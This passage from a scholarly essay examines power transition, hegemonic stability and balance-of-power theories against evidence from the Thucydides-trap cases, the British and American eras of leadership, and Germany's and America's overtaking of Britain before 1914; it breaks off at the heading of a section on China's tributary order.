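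Unlike Allison's list, Lebow's data include the number of years that states spent in each category. Dominant powers started 24 wars in 247 years, or nearly ten per century. Ordinary great powers started 49 in a combined 1,259 years, or about four per century. For rising powers, Lebow gives 29 wars in one passage and 16 in another, over 643 years, so their rate is either slightly higher than that of ordinary great powers or well below it. The high rate for dominant powers supports the balance-of-power theorists' fear of preponderance, but all 247 years come from two countries, France and the United States.

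He also found that wars that drew in most of the great powers rarely began as contests for leadership. In six of the nine wars, the attacker expected a short war against a weaker state and misjudged who would join. Wan similarly blames alliances more than shifts in power for hegemonic wars, including the war between Athens and Sparta.

Lebow's *Why Nations Still Fight* (2025) collects all significant uses of armed force between states since 1945 and finds serious miscalculation in nearly three-quarters of them. Weaker states started a substantial share, and in many cases Lebow found no sign that the attackers had tried to work out the balance of power. If leaders do not make this comparison, that is a problem for both balance-of-power theory and its rivals. But miscalculation is easier to recognise after a defeat. The data also include no hegemonic wars and leave out governments that weighed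 up the odds and decided not to fight.

The United States used force most often, followed by Russia. A hegemonic stability theorist might say that the United States was enforcing the rules in some of these cases, while Lebow thinks that states that claim to uphold order are often the ones that threaten it.

### Why 12 in 16 is not a 75 per cent risk

Allison accepts that 16 cases are too few to support general laws and says he only meant to explore a phenomenon. Yet he wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2015 that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not." That inference holds only if peaceful cases were as likely as wars to be included in the list.

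Historians are probably more likely to describe a threat to displace the leading state when war followed than when it did not. Suppose 60 rising powers caught up with a leading state and 12 of them fought it. Historians would describe such a threat in all 12 wars, because they had a war to explain. If they did so in only four of the 48 peaceful cases, the list would contain 12 wars in 16 cases, although the real rate was 12 in 60, or 20 per cent. Hanania adds that rivalry is partly a choice. A leading state that steps aside, as France did in Indochina, drops out of the sample, and so does a rising state that never challenges the leader.

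Longer cases are also more likely to include a war. Suppose any two great powers have a 3 per cent chance of war each year, whether or not either is rising. The chance of at least one war between them is 26 per cent over ten years and 78 per cent (1 − 0.97^50) over 50 years, slightly above the share of cases in Allison's list that ended in war. Harvard's case of the Habsburgs and the Ottomans covers two centuries. A collection of essays edited by James Lacey, which also covers 16 rivalries, treats some 700 years of conflict between Rome or Byzantium and Persia as one. According to Lebow, the great powers were at war in 95 per cent of the years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, against 29 per cent between 1815 and 1914, so almost any long rivalry from the earlier period would include a war.

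Organski's theory is closely related to Allison's, but it raises another objection to Allison's method. Unlike Organski and Kugler, Allison did not rank states by a fixed measure. He also did not record which challengers were dissatisfied, so his list cannot show why 12 of its 16 cases ended in war and four did not.

Porter (2022), in *Thucydides Lives in Asia*, defends the trap but recommends starting from power transitions instead of wars. He would also count cold wars, in which states knowingly risk a major war without fighting one. The NYU team would go further and study the quality of relations instead of war. These are sensible ways to learn about rivalry, but great powers also quarrel when no power transition is under way, so a wider definition of the outcome makes a comparison group even more necessary.

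To build a fair list, researchers would choose a measure of power, a size of shift and a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, before looking at which states fought. They would then compare pairs in which one state was catching up with pairs from the same decades in which neither was, matched for distance, border disputes and allies. Statistical tests of overtaking include some of these steps, but seldom the matching. To judge whether a challenger was dissatisfied or a leader afraid, historians could read only documents from before the period began, ideally without knowing which pair they came from, although most historians would guess the pair if they read German dispatches from 1910.

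## Order under British and American leadership

Lists of rivalries cover periods when leadership was in dispute, but hegemonic stability theory also predicts open trade and few wars among the great powers when one state is far ahead. Since industrialisation, only Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945 have held anything like that position. These periods are usually compared with the 1930s, when neither state led.

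### British power and open trade

Krasner tested his theory by dividing the years from 1820 to the early 1970s into six periods. He considered trade to be opening up when tariffs fell, trade grew faster than national income, and less of it took place inside blocs that tied an industrial country to poorer ones. He measured a leading state's power by its income per head, the size of its economy, and its shares of world trade and foreign investment.

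| Period | Leading state | Trade | Does it fit the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opening | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, declining | Closing modestly | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Opening | Not well |
| 1919–1939 | United States ahead | Closing | Not well |
| 1945–1960 | United States far ahead | Opening | Yes |
| 1960 to early 1970s | United States, declining | Opening further | Not well |

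Krasner's argument succeeds in three cases out of six, about what guessing would produce, and even those cases fit it loosely. By his figures, the American economy was larger than Britain's by 1860, so Britain was not the outsized state his argument requires, although it had twice France's share of world trade. Germany raised its tariffs in 1879, as Britain's lead was peaking. Over the next two decades Britain's income per head fell from 1.30 to 1.05 times America's, but its lead in trade hardly changed and its lead in foreign investment grew. Krasner says that cheap grain from the American Midwest, which new railways had brought within reach of Europe, set off the tariffs. European landowners would have wanted protection from that grain however strong Britain was.

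*Hegemonic stability theory*, a Middlebury College wiki page, points out that Krasner sometimes treats power as a matter of degree and sometimes asks only whether a hegemon exists. For 1880–1900, the first approach predicts that trade would close because Britain was declining, while the second predicts that it would stay open because Britain was still easily the largest trader.

Krasner explains the cases that don't fit his theory by arguing that policy lags behind power. Governments change course after a shock, and their old policies strengthen the groups that resist the next change. Free trade enriched British exporters and the bankers of the City of London, who kept Britain open after its lead had shrunk. A century of protection similarly strengthened American manufacturers, and congressional committees gave them easy access to the people who set tariffs. This explanation is convincing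 as history, but it weakens the theory. The United States led on all four of Krasner's measures by the 1920s but did not make a serious effort to open world trade until after 1945. If policy can trail power by a quarter of a century, power alone predicts little about policy in any particular decade. *Realism and Postwar US Trade Policy* also finds only a weak link between power and policy in the later period, both for America's general openness and for the industries it chose to protect.

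Britain may not have caused trade to open, even when its power and trade openness rose together. The political scientist Timothy McKeown argued in 1983 that Britain did little to make other European states lower their tariffs, and that the business cycle explained their tariffs better. Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, in 1846 without demanding anything in return, giving up its best bargaining chip. Krasner's strongest European example is the Cobden–Chevalier treaty of 1860, which removed most barriers between Britain and France. Yet by Krasner's own account, Napoleon III cared more about good relations with Britain than about trade. France then signed similar treaties with its neighbours, which did not want British goods to have an advantage over theirs in the French market.

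McKeown's doubts are weaker outside Europe, since Britain forced India into the world economy and intervened often in Latin America. Britain could coerce weak countries, and its example and large market may have influenced European countries. The United States kept its tariffs high, and Britain could neither force nor tempt it to lower them.

### Wars under British leadership

The nineteenth century was fairly peaceful by earlier standards. By Lebow's count, 29 per cent of the years between 1815 and 1914 were years at war, compared with 71 per cent in the eighteenth century. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, count only wars with major powers on both sides and list five between 1816 and 1913: the Crimean War, the Franco-Austrian War of 1859, the Austro-Prussian War, the Franco-Prussian War and the Russo-Japanese War. By their figures, an average pair of major powers was at war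 less than 0.5 per cent of the time.

The timing of these wars fits hegemonic stability theory poorly. Four of the five took place between 1853 and 1871, while Britain's power was rising and trade was opening. Britain fought in the first and stayed out of the other three. Between 1880 and 1900, as Britain's lead shrank and tariffs rose, no great powers fought each other. Since open trade and peace did not go together, evidence that Britain promoted one does not show that it promoted the other.

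Hegemonic theorists can reply that their theory concerns general wars, and that none broke out until Germany had caught up with Britain. But Gilpin himself classed Europe before 1914 as a system in which several powers checked one another, and Britain's small army could hardly have stopped Prussia in 1866 or 1870. Balance-of-power theorists can therefore cite the century's peace as evidence for their theory at least as easily.

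### The Depression and the missing leader

Kindleberger blamed the depth of the Depression on the lack of a leader, and there is plenty of evidence that no country would lend in the crisis, keep its markets open or stabilise currencies. American investors had lent heavily to Germany in the 1920s, but in 1928 many of them turned to the booming New York stock market instead. When Austria's largest bank failed in May 1931, foreign central banks lent too little and too slowly to stop the panic, which spread to Germany and then to Britain. The United States raised its already high tariffs with the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930, and other countries followed. Governments met in London in 1933 hoping to stabilise exchange rates, but President Roosevelt had just taken the dollar off gold and would not commit himself.

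Krasner describes a circular flow of money that made the loss of American lending especially damaging. American loans helped Germany pay reparations to Britain and France, which used the money to repay their war debts to the United States. The American government denied that the debts and reparations were connected. President Hoover called for a pause in both kinds of payment in June 1931, but the next year the government refused to attend the conference that in effect ended reparations.

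The United States may not have been able to lead even if it had wanted to. Krasner notes that its share of world trade in the late 1920s was only 26 per cent larger than the next state's, whereas Britain's share in the late nineteenth century had been about twice as large as any other state's.

Economic historians have offered other explanations of the Depression. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz (1963) blamed the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, for letting the country's money supply fall by about a third between 1929 and 1933. Barry Eichengreen (1992) put more blame on the gold standard, under which governments promised to exchange their currencies for a fixed amount of gold. A central bank that lent freely risked losing its gold, so governments raised interest rates and cut spending as the slump got worse. Countries that left gold early tended to recover sooner. By 1935 industrial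 production was above its 1929 level in Britain and Sweden, but far below it in France, which stayed on gold until 1936. Tariffs probably mattered less. American imports fell by 40 per cent after Smoot-Hawley, and Douglas Irwin attributed nearly a quarter of that fall to higher tariffs, including the extra burden that falling prices added to fixed duties.

These explanations are partly compatible with Kindleberger's, because a large American loan in 1931 might have saved the banks of central Europe. But they cast doubt on his idea of what a leader should do. If the gold standard spread the slump, a leader that spent its money keeping every currency tied to gold would have prolonged it. And if Friedman and Schwartz are right, the Federal Reserve could have helped the whole world by doing its domestic job properly. Eichengreen also doubted that Britain alone had held the system together before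 1914. In the banking crisis of 1890, the Bank of England had to borrow gold from the Bank of France. His account of the earlier period is closer to Keohane's cooperation among several states than to leadership by one.

The interwar years also show a problem with the definition of a hegemon. The United States easily had the world's largest economy in the 1920s, but the disorder that followed does not count against hegemonic stability theory because the country was unwilling to lead. If scholars call a state willing only when it keeps order, leadership and order will coincide by definition. To test the theory, they would have to judge willingness from earlier evidence, such as America's tariff increase of 1922 and its refusal to join the League of Nations, which would have justified a forecast of trouble well before 1929.

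### One great power after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States became the only great power, a condition scholars call unipolarity. Waltz and others expected new great powers to restore a balance before long. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the American lead would last and would keep the peace. No state could hope to defeat the United States in a war or a long rivalry, so none would try to take its place. Other strong states also had little reason to compete with one another, because the side the United States supported would win. They would do better to cooperate with it than to try in vain to balance against it. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

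In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro accepts that a system with one great power has, by definition, no great-power wars, but he argues that wars involving weaker states can still occur. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could seek protection from the other. Under unipolarity, a state that quarrels with the United States has no such protector, so it may arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, or test how much change the United States will allow. Either can lead to war, even if the United States only wants to preserve the existing order. If it withdraws instead, wars among the other states become more likely.

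Monteiro counts interstate wars in which a great power took part. A "great-power year" is one great power in one year, so each year of the Cold War counts as two, one for the United States and one for the Soviet Union. The last column shows his figures recalculated per calendar year.

| Period | Great powers counted | Great-power years at war | Wars involving a great power | Such wars per decade |
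|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Five to eight | 18% | 33 | 2.5 |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 3 | 0.7 |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 4 | 1.8 |

Unipolarity has by far the worst record of war per great-power year. Wars involving a great power were more common per decade before 1945, when there were more great powers to fight them. The Cold War still looks calmer than the period after it, partly because Monteiro counts only the two superpowers and so leaves out the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956 and China's invasion of Vietnam in 1979.

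The four wars after 1990 are those over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Wohlforth (2012) calls Monteiro's measures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'", and points out that both conflicts soon became struggles between a recognised government and insurgents. If we count each invasion only until the old government fell, the United States was at war in four of the 22 years, or 18 per cent, the same as Monteiro's figure for 1816–1945. (The earlier wars would need the same treatment before the comparison was fair.)

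Wohlforth prefers to measure peace by the total number of wars, the number of people killed in them, the chance that any state is at war in a given year, the burden of military spending, and each person's risk of dying in organised violence. He wrote that by all these measures unipolarity was the most peaceful period since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. But he conceded that his earlier argument covered only major powers and depended on America choosing to protect important regions.

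The two sets of figures are compatible, because the world can become safer while its strongest state fights more often. Wohlforth's figures better measure peace for most people, but Monteiro is right that a lack of rivals does not restrain the leader. Monteiro's explanation fits Iraq better than Afghanistan, which the United States invaded because the Taliban government was sheltering the group behind the attacks of September 2001. The Taliban's lack of a great-power protector made the invasion easier but does not explain why it happened.

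### Nuclear weapons and the shortage of cases

American leadership and nuclear weapons arrived together in 1945, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949. No great powers have fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953. That peace held while the United States had a Soviet rival and continued after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it did not require unipolarity. Deterrence could explain both periods. But a hegemonic theorist can answer that the American economy was far ahead throughout, and that there has been no period since 1945 without nuclear weapons or without American leadership to use for comparison. Wohlforth himself acknowledges in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) that many scholars doubt whether unipolarity caused the low level of rivalry among major powers that accompanied it.

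Deterrence may also explain part of Monteiro's pattern. Iraq, Serbia and Afghanistan had no nuclear weapons, and he defines minor powers as those that cannot deter the United States.

Scholars disagree about whether the peace needs a special explanation. Levy cited a calculation, based on the wars of the previous five centuries, that put the chance of 44 years without a great-power war at about 0.005. Siverson and Ward reply that long periods of peace between two major powers are common. Counting each pair separately, they found 2,660 years of peace, and in about a third of those years the pair had been at peace for at least 42 years. Levy's figure, however, concerns peace among all the great powers at once, which is harder to achieve than peace between two. But it also assumes that great powers were as likely to fight in 1950 as in 1550, although their wars had been getting rarer for centuries.

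Siverson and Ward also compare 1871–1913 with 1947–2000. Each period had one war between major powers, the first in Manchuria and the second in Korea, but the earlier period averaged about 20 pairs of major powers that could have fought, compared with 12 in the later period. The comparison shows that long periods of near-peace do not require nuclear weapons, but it cannot show whether these weapons prevented a war after 1945.

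### American preponderance in the 2020s

When Monteiro wrote in 2011, American military spending was close to half of the world total. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the share at 37 per cent for 2024, still about three times China's. In the same year China's GDP was below parity with America's at market exchange rates, at about 64 per cent, but above it, at about 130 per cent, after adjustment for China's lower prices.

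The scholarly debate partly follows this split. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States remained safely above China and far above everyone else. Shifrinson (2023) replied in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* that the American era was over. Toft (2025) notes that the question is still hotly debated but concludes that the system is most likely changing, as America's lead and the order built around it erode.

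Wohlforth's description of the period as uniquely peaceful now seems dated. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. He would expect conflict to rise as the American lead shrinks, but most of these conflicts were within countries, which his argument barely covers. Krasner's theory predicts that a declining leader will raise tariffs. The average American tariff did reach its highest level since the 1930s in 2025, but this was about half a century after he first reported the decline.

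Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 fits several accounts. Wohlforth had warned that his argument applied less strongly to a conflict between a strong state and a weaker one without close ties to the United States. Monteiro expected such wars mainly if the United States disengaged, yet the United States had been arming and training Ukrainian forces for years. Nuclear deterrence may explain why it sent weapons instead of troops, but deterrence did not protect Ukraine. Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s, and no treaty obliged any great power to fight for it.

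## How Germany and the United States overtook Britain

Germany and the United States both overtook Britain in the half-century before 1914. Germany then fought Britain in two world wars, while the United States became Britain's ally. Both cases involve the same leading state in the same period, so they make a fairer comparison than most pairs on Allison's list. Power transition theorists would expect the outcomes to differ because Germany was dissatisfied with the British-led order and the United States was not. Copeland doubts that Britain was the reason Germany went to war.

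### When each overtaking happened

The GDP figures below come from the economic historian Angus Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, which measures Russia within the later borders of the Soviet Union. The steel figures for 1880 come from a minister's answer to Parliament, Hansard's *Pig Iron Output*, and those for 1913 from *Industry, War and Power* (2017), a classroom handout. Most of the naval figures come from a British Admiralty return in the Manawatu Herald's *Naval Expenditure* (1914). The American naval figures, for 1906 and 1913, come from the Office of Naval Intelligence's *Information Concerning Some of the Principal Navies of the World* (1913) and are converted at 4.87 dollars to the pound.

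The simplified CINC scores average each state's share of the four states' steel output, energy use and military personnel. Scores on the full index, in Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, would differ.

| Measure | Year | Britain | Germany | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (billions of 1990 dollars) | 1870 | 100 | 71 | 84 | 98 |
| | 1913 | 225 | 237 | 232 | 517 |
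| Steel (millions of tons) | 1880 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| | 1913 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 4.8 | 31.8 |
| Simplified CINC (% of the four) | 1890 | 33 | 24 | 16 | 27 |
| | 1900 | 26 | 23 | 21 | 30 |
| | 1913 | 17 | 26 | 20 | 37 |
| Naval spending (£ millions) | 1905 | 37 | 11 | 12 | 21 |
| | 1914 | 52 | 23 | 26 | 29 |

The dates of the overtakings vary widely with the measure.

| Measure | United States passed Britain | Germany passed Britain |
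|---|---|---|
| GDP | Soon after 1870 | By 1908 |
| Steel | 1885–90 | 1890–95 |
| Simplified CINC | 1890–1900 | 1900–10 |
| GDP including colonies | Not by 1913 | Not by 1913 |
| Naval spending | Not by 1914 | Not by 1914 |

The GDP dates come from Carreras and Josephson's *Growing at the Production Frontier*, which also estimates the output of each state's colonies in 1913. Including colonies, Britain produced $565 billion, the United States $528 billion and Germany $288 billion, so Germany was far below parity. But most of the colonial output came from India, where much of it went to keeping a poor population alive, so Britain could spend less on a war than its total suggests.

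Measured by GDP excluding colonies, the United States overtook Britain faster than Germany did, and by a larger margin. If growth had been steady between 1870 and 1913, American GDP would have passed 120 per cent of Britain's, the upper limit of parity, in about 1880 and reached about 160 per cent by 1895. Germany gained on Britain by less than 1 per cent a year. At that rate it would have entered the parity range in the early 1880s and stayed there until the late 1920s. The war of 1914 therefore fits Organski's theory, but so would a war in almost any year of that roughly 45-year period.

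### The fleet laws and the naval race

Germany's parliament passed a Fleet Law in 1898 and a second in 1900, which doubled the planned fleet to 38 battleships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the programme, had told the Kaiser in an 1897 memorandum that Britain was Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea. He thought that a German fleet about two-thirds the size of Britain's could do so much damage that Britain would avoid a fight and accommodate Germany's ambitions overseas. The memorandum and the laws are the best documentary evidence for the view that Germany was a dissatisfied challenger to Britain.

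Britain was slow to treat Germany as its main rival. Hansard's *Naval Expenditure of Foreign Countries* put French and Russian naval spending above Germany's in 1903, and fear of those two countries shaped British shipbuilding until well after 1906, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Yet Germany had already narrowed the gap with Britain, which spent about three times as much as Germany on new warships in 1898–99 but only about twice as much in 1902–03 (Hansard, 1911).

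In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made older ones obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany could now compete in a class of ship in which Britain had only a short lead. It planned to build three large ships a year under a law of 1906, and four a year under a law of 1908. After a public panic, Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts in 1909. Britain was winning the race by April 1913, when it had 24 dreadnoughts in service, counting battle cruisers (faster ships with thinner armour), against Germany's 14. Its lead was about 71 per cent, above its target of 60 per cent.

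Germany's diplomacy did as much as its navy to unite its rivals. In 1905 the Kaiser landed at Tangier to oppose French plans for Morocco, partly to show France that its recent agreement with Britain was worthless. Britain backed France at the conference that followed. In 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to the Moroccan port of Agadir and demanded compensation for French expansion there. David Lloyd George, the British chancellor, publicly warned that Britain would not let others ignore its interests, and Germany settled for a strip of the French Congo.

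In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek a limit on shipbuilding. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a continental war. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, and the German navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, would not give up his new fleet bill. The failure resembles a commitment problem, because even if Britain had traded neutrality for fewer ships, a Germany that had defeated France and Russia would have had the resources to build the ships later.

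Yet tension eased after the mission failed. Britain and Germany worked together to contain the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, and by June 1914 they had drafted agreements on the Baghdad railway and the future of Portugal's colonies. German naval spending nearly doubled between 1906 and 1911, but rose by only about 4 per cent over the next two years, while Britain's rose by about 9 per cent. Germany's military personnel, mostly soldiers, increased from 694,000 in 1910 to 891,000 in 1914. Germany was shifting its effort from its navy to its army, and its main enemies on land were France and Russia. This counts against treating the war as the climax of a contest with Britain.

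### Who chose war in July 1914

A Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary decided to crush Serbia, and on 5–6 July Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary even if Russia intervened. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on the 28th. Russia ordered general mobilisation on the 30th. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on the 3rd. It invaded Belgium on the 4th, and Britain declared war on Germany that night.

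A power transition theorist can point out that Germany had recently overtaken Britain in GDP, resented its place in the world and went to war within a few years, about when Organski and Kugler would expect. But German leaders tried to keep Britain out. On 29 July Bethmann offered to take no French territory in Europe if Britain stayed neutral. On 1 August the Kaiser wanted to send the whole army against Russia after a mistaken report that Britain would stay neutral and restrain France. 1914-1918-Online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* recounts that Karl Max von Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, later stressed that his government had been ready to risk British entry. Accepting that risk supports Organski's theory less than a wish to fight Britain would. His followers can reply that victory on the continent would have made Germany much better able to challenge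 Britain later.

Copeland argues that German leaders wanted a major war because they thought their army was at its peak and Russia would soon surpass it. Several documents support him. Gottlieb von Jagow, the foreign secretary, wrote to Ambassador Lichnowsky on 18 July 1914 that Russia was not ready to fight yet but would be in a few years, when its numbers, railways and Baltic fleet would overwhelm Germany. The diary of Kurt Riezler, Chancellor Bethmann's secretary, records Bethmann's dread of Russia's growth, although historians dispute whether Riezler later rewrote the July entries. Jagow's letter is better evidence because he wrote it during the crisis, but he was trying to win over a sceptical Lichnowsky and denied wanting a preventive war.

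The fear was already evident on 8 December 1912, when the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, called for war as soon as possible at a meeting with the Kaiser. Tirpitz asked for a delay of 18 months. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes describe a surge afterwards in German press articles warning that Russia would attack in 1917 unless Germany struck first. The historian John Röhl thinks Germany had already decided on war that November and met in December to consider postponing it because Britain had threatened to intervene. Most historians doubt that the meeting set a date for war. The meeting is good evidence of what Moltke wanted, but it reveals little about what Bethmann, who was absent, decided 19 months later.

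The figures on national power only partly support Copeland's argument. In 1913 Russia had about two and a half times as many people as Germany but produced about 37 per cent as much per head. If its output per head had reached 50 per cent of Germany's, its economy would have been about 28 per cent larger. But Russia was not closing the gap. Carreras and Josephson put its growth from 1870 to 1913 at 2.4 per cent a year, against Germany's 2.9. Relative to Germany's, its steel output fell from 35 per cent in 1900 to 27 per cent in 1913. German fears made more sense in military terms. A new programme would have enlarged Russia's peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring it to the German frontier faster.

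Troop numbers also give little support to Copeland's claim that Germany was militarily superior. In 1914 Russia had 1.35 million military personnel and France had 910,000, both more than Germany. He has to rely on the quality of Germany's officers, artillery and reserves, which were impressive but are easier for a historian to judge after seeing how the armies performed in the war.

Bethmann's behaviour at the end of July raises another difficulty. On the night of 29–30 July, after a warning from London, he urged Austria to occupy Belgrade, halt there and negotiate. Copeland thinks Bethmann was trying to make Russia look like the aggressor, and Bethmann certainly cared about that. A simpler explanation is that he preferred a quick Austrian victory over Serbia to a war with Russia and France, but feared Russia enough to prefer that war to letting Austria collapse. This would explain why he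 took a large risk early in July but hesitated when he learned that Britain would probably fight too. It also fits the documents better than either a planned war or a pure accident.

Austria had its own reasons for fighting. Serbia had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars, and Austrian leaders feared that it would draw away the empire's South Slavs. Minutes of the Austro-Hungarian ministers' meeting on 7 July show that all but the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, thought a purely diplomatic success worthless. In *July 1914 revisited and revised*, Williamson, Levy and Vasquez (2014) describe an erosion of the old view that Germany was fully responsible. The minutes are strong evidence that Vienna chose a war against Serbia, but Germany had already promised its support. Organski's and Copeland's theories would have given little reason to look at Vienna, because Austria was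 neither overtaking another state nor the strongest military power.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose essay H-Diplo/ISSF discusses, accepts the usual view that Germany fought a preventive war but finds similar thinking among Russian and French leaders. He concludes that this thinking cannot by itself show that Germany was chiefly responsible. His finding also creates a problem for Copeland, because if all three governments feared that delay would hurt them, fear of decline does not explain why one of them attacked.

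The German historian Fritz Fischer instead stressed ambition, arguing in the 1960s that German leaders wanted to dominate Europe and saw the crisis as their chance. The best-known document he cited, a list of war aims that Bethmann approved in September 1914, dates from after the fighting began, so it may record what victory seemed to offer more than why Germany went to war. The Claremont Review of Books' *Russian War Guilt* describes how later historians modified Fischer's thesis by giving more weight to Berlin's fear of Russia.

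Alliances and war plans turned the Balkan war into a European one. Because France was Russia's ally, the German army planned to defeat France first by going through Belgium. A quarrel over Serbia thus led to the invasion of a country that Britain had promised to protect. The war also lasted longer than many leaders expected. Kim and Morrow cite Geoffrey Blainey's point that general wars drag on partly because no outside power is left to force a settlement by threatening to join in. But alliances alone cannot explain the timing, since the main ones had existed for two decades.

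British motives fit balance-of-power theory better than either rival theory. In a 1907 memorandum, the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe warned that Britain could not accept a Germany supreme both on land and at sea. In 1914 the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, feared that Germany would dominate the continent if it crushed France. The German threat to Belgium also mattered greatly, because it persuaded most of a divided cabinet to fight.

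### How Britain gave way to the United States

In 1895 Britain and Venezuela were disputing the border of British Guiana. Richard Olney, the American secretary of state, demanded arbitration and declared the United States practically sovereign on the continent. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, replied that the Monroe Doctrine, under which the United States opposed any extension of European control in the Americas, had no standing in international law. That December President Grover Cleveland told Congress that the United States would determine the border itself and should resist any British attempt to take land beyond it. Newspapers in both countries discussed war.

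Britain conceded that the United States could intervene in a European power's dispute in the Americas, but lost little else. In January 1896 the cabinet decided, against Salisbury's inclination, to seek a settlement. In 1899 the arbitrators awarded Britain about nine-tenths of the disputed land, which mattered less to the United States than establishing that it could intervene.

The next concession affected military power directly. An 1850 treaty barred both Britain and the United States from controlling a canal across Central America alone. In 1900 Britain agreed to let the United States build one alone but not fortify it. The Senate demanded changes, and the second Hay–Pauncefote Treaty, of November 1901, dropped the ban on fortifications. The Admiralty had warned that such a canal would help the United States in a war by letting it move warships quickly between the oceans. In 1903 the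 British member of a tribunal on Alaska's border sided with the Americans against Canada. Britain then withdrew most of its warships from North American and Caribbean waters, and later handed its naval bases at Halifax and Esquimalt to Canada.

Britain could still fight at sea. In 1900 it had about 1.07 million tons of warships, against 333,000 for the United States. But it needed most of them in Europe, and Canada had a long land frontier that Britain could not hold against a determined invasion. Salisbury wrote in 1902 that America was bound to forge ahead, and that Britain, by staying out of the American Civil War, had missed its one chance to weaken it. This was preventive reasoning from the leader of a declining state, but he concluded that it was too late to act on it. His view fits Kugler and Zagare's claim that an old leader gives way once the challenger is much stronger, if we measure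 strength by the economy.

### Why the American overtaking stayed peaceful

Organski's school can argue that the United States was satisfied, since it sold food to an open British market, borrowed in London and benefited from sea lanes that the Royal Navy protected. But the government that sent Olney's note was dissatisfied with British influence in its own region and used threats to reduce it. Similarity scores cannot show whether the United States was satisfied, because it had no alliances to compare. American satisfaction looks at least partly like a result of British concessions, so it may not be an independent cause of peace. Holmes points out in *The Anatomy of Peaceful Power Transitions* that even during the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted to curb British supremacy at sea, though he hoped to do it through the peace settlement.

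Distance made those concessions less risky for Britain. Holmes notes that Germany lay just across the North Sea, while the United States and Japan, which were also building large fleets, were thousands of miles away. A strong American fleet in the Caribbean threatened British trade and colonies there, but a German fleet as strong as Britain's could have cut off Britain's food imports or covered an invasion. Conceding naval superiority to Germany would have weakened Britain's bargaining position in every later dispute, the kind of concession that Fearon and Powell consider hardest for a state to make. However, distance had not prevented war between Britain and the United States in 1812, and Canada gave them a shared border.

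Britain and the United States also shared a language and elected governments, while the German chancellor answered to the Kaiser rather than to parliament. In 1896 many politicians on both sides called an Anglo-American war fratricidal, though public opinion had welcomed Cleveland's message. Shared institutions may explain why the governments stepped back, but the institutions had existed for decades while relations were poor, so they cannot easily explain why relations improved after 1895.

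Another explanation is that Britain gave way to the United States because it was more worried about Germany. The timing only partly supports this. In January 1896 the Kaiser congratulated the Boer president Paul Kruger on defeating a British raid, and British anger quickly turned from Washington to Berlin. But France and Russia were still Britain's main naval worries then and when it signed the canal treaty. It is safer to say that Britain had too many possible enemies, and that the German threat made an existing policy more attractive after about 1905.

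Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, find that the Anglo-American rivalry was the only one of their four cases to end without war, and argue that skilful leaders can prevent war. British leaders chose their concessions well, but the United States also mostly wanted things that Britain could give up without serious harm.

### Five differences and two cases

The two cases differed in the challenger's satisfaction with the international order, its distance from Britain, its institutions, how far it had moved ahead when the crises came, and Britain's other worries at the time. Any one of these five differences, or any combination of them, could explain why Britain fought Germany but not the United States, which leaves 31 possible explanations. More precise measurement would not narrow them down, because all five factors differ between the two cases.

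Britain accommodated the United States, the larger economy, and fought Germany, the smaller one, which is evidence against judging danger by economic size alone. This fits the version of balance-of-power theory that concerns nearby armies. The United States had only 164,000 soldiers and sailors in 1914, less than a fifth of Germany's total. But Germany was closer to Britain and also had the larger army, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

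Britain's other rivals offer a little evidence about how distance and shared institutions affected its relations. Japan was distant and much less democratic than Britain, yet it became an ally in 1902, so shared institutions were not necessary for good relations. Japan then attacked British colonies in 1941, so distance did not guarantee good relations. France was a nearby republic that almost fought Britain over the Sudan in 1898 and settled its colonial disputes with Britain in 1904. But neither Japan nor France was overtaking Britain at the time of these agreements, and Britain might have bargained differently if they had been.

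## The Chinese tributary order in East Asia

For centuries China was much larger than any of its settled neighbours, whereas Britain's main rivals were never far behind it and two of them overtook it within decades. Under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1912) dynasties, the kings of Korea and Vietnam, and for a time the rulers of Japan, formally accepted a lower rank than the Chinese emperor, in what historians call the tributary order. Hegemonic stability theorists would expect peace under such a leader, while balance-of-power theorists would expect the smaller states to combine against China, or China to conquer them.

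### Investiture, tribute and trade

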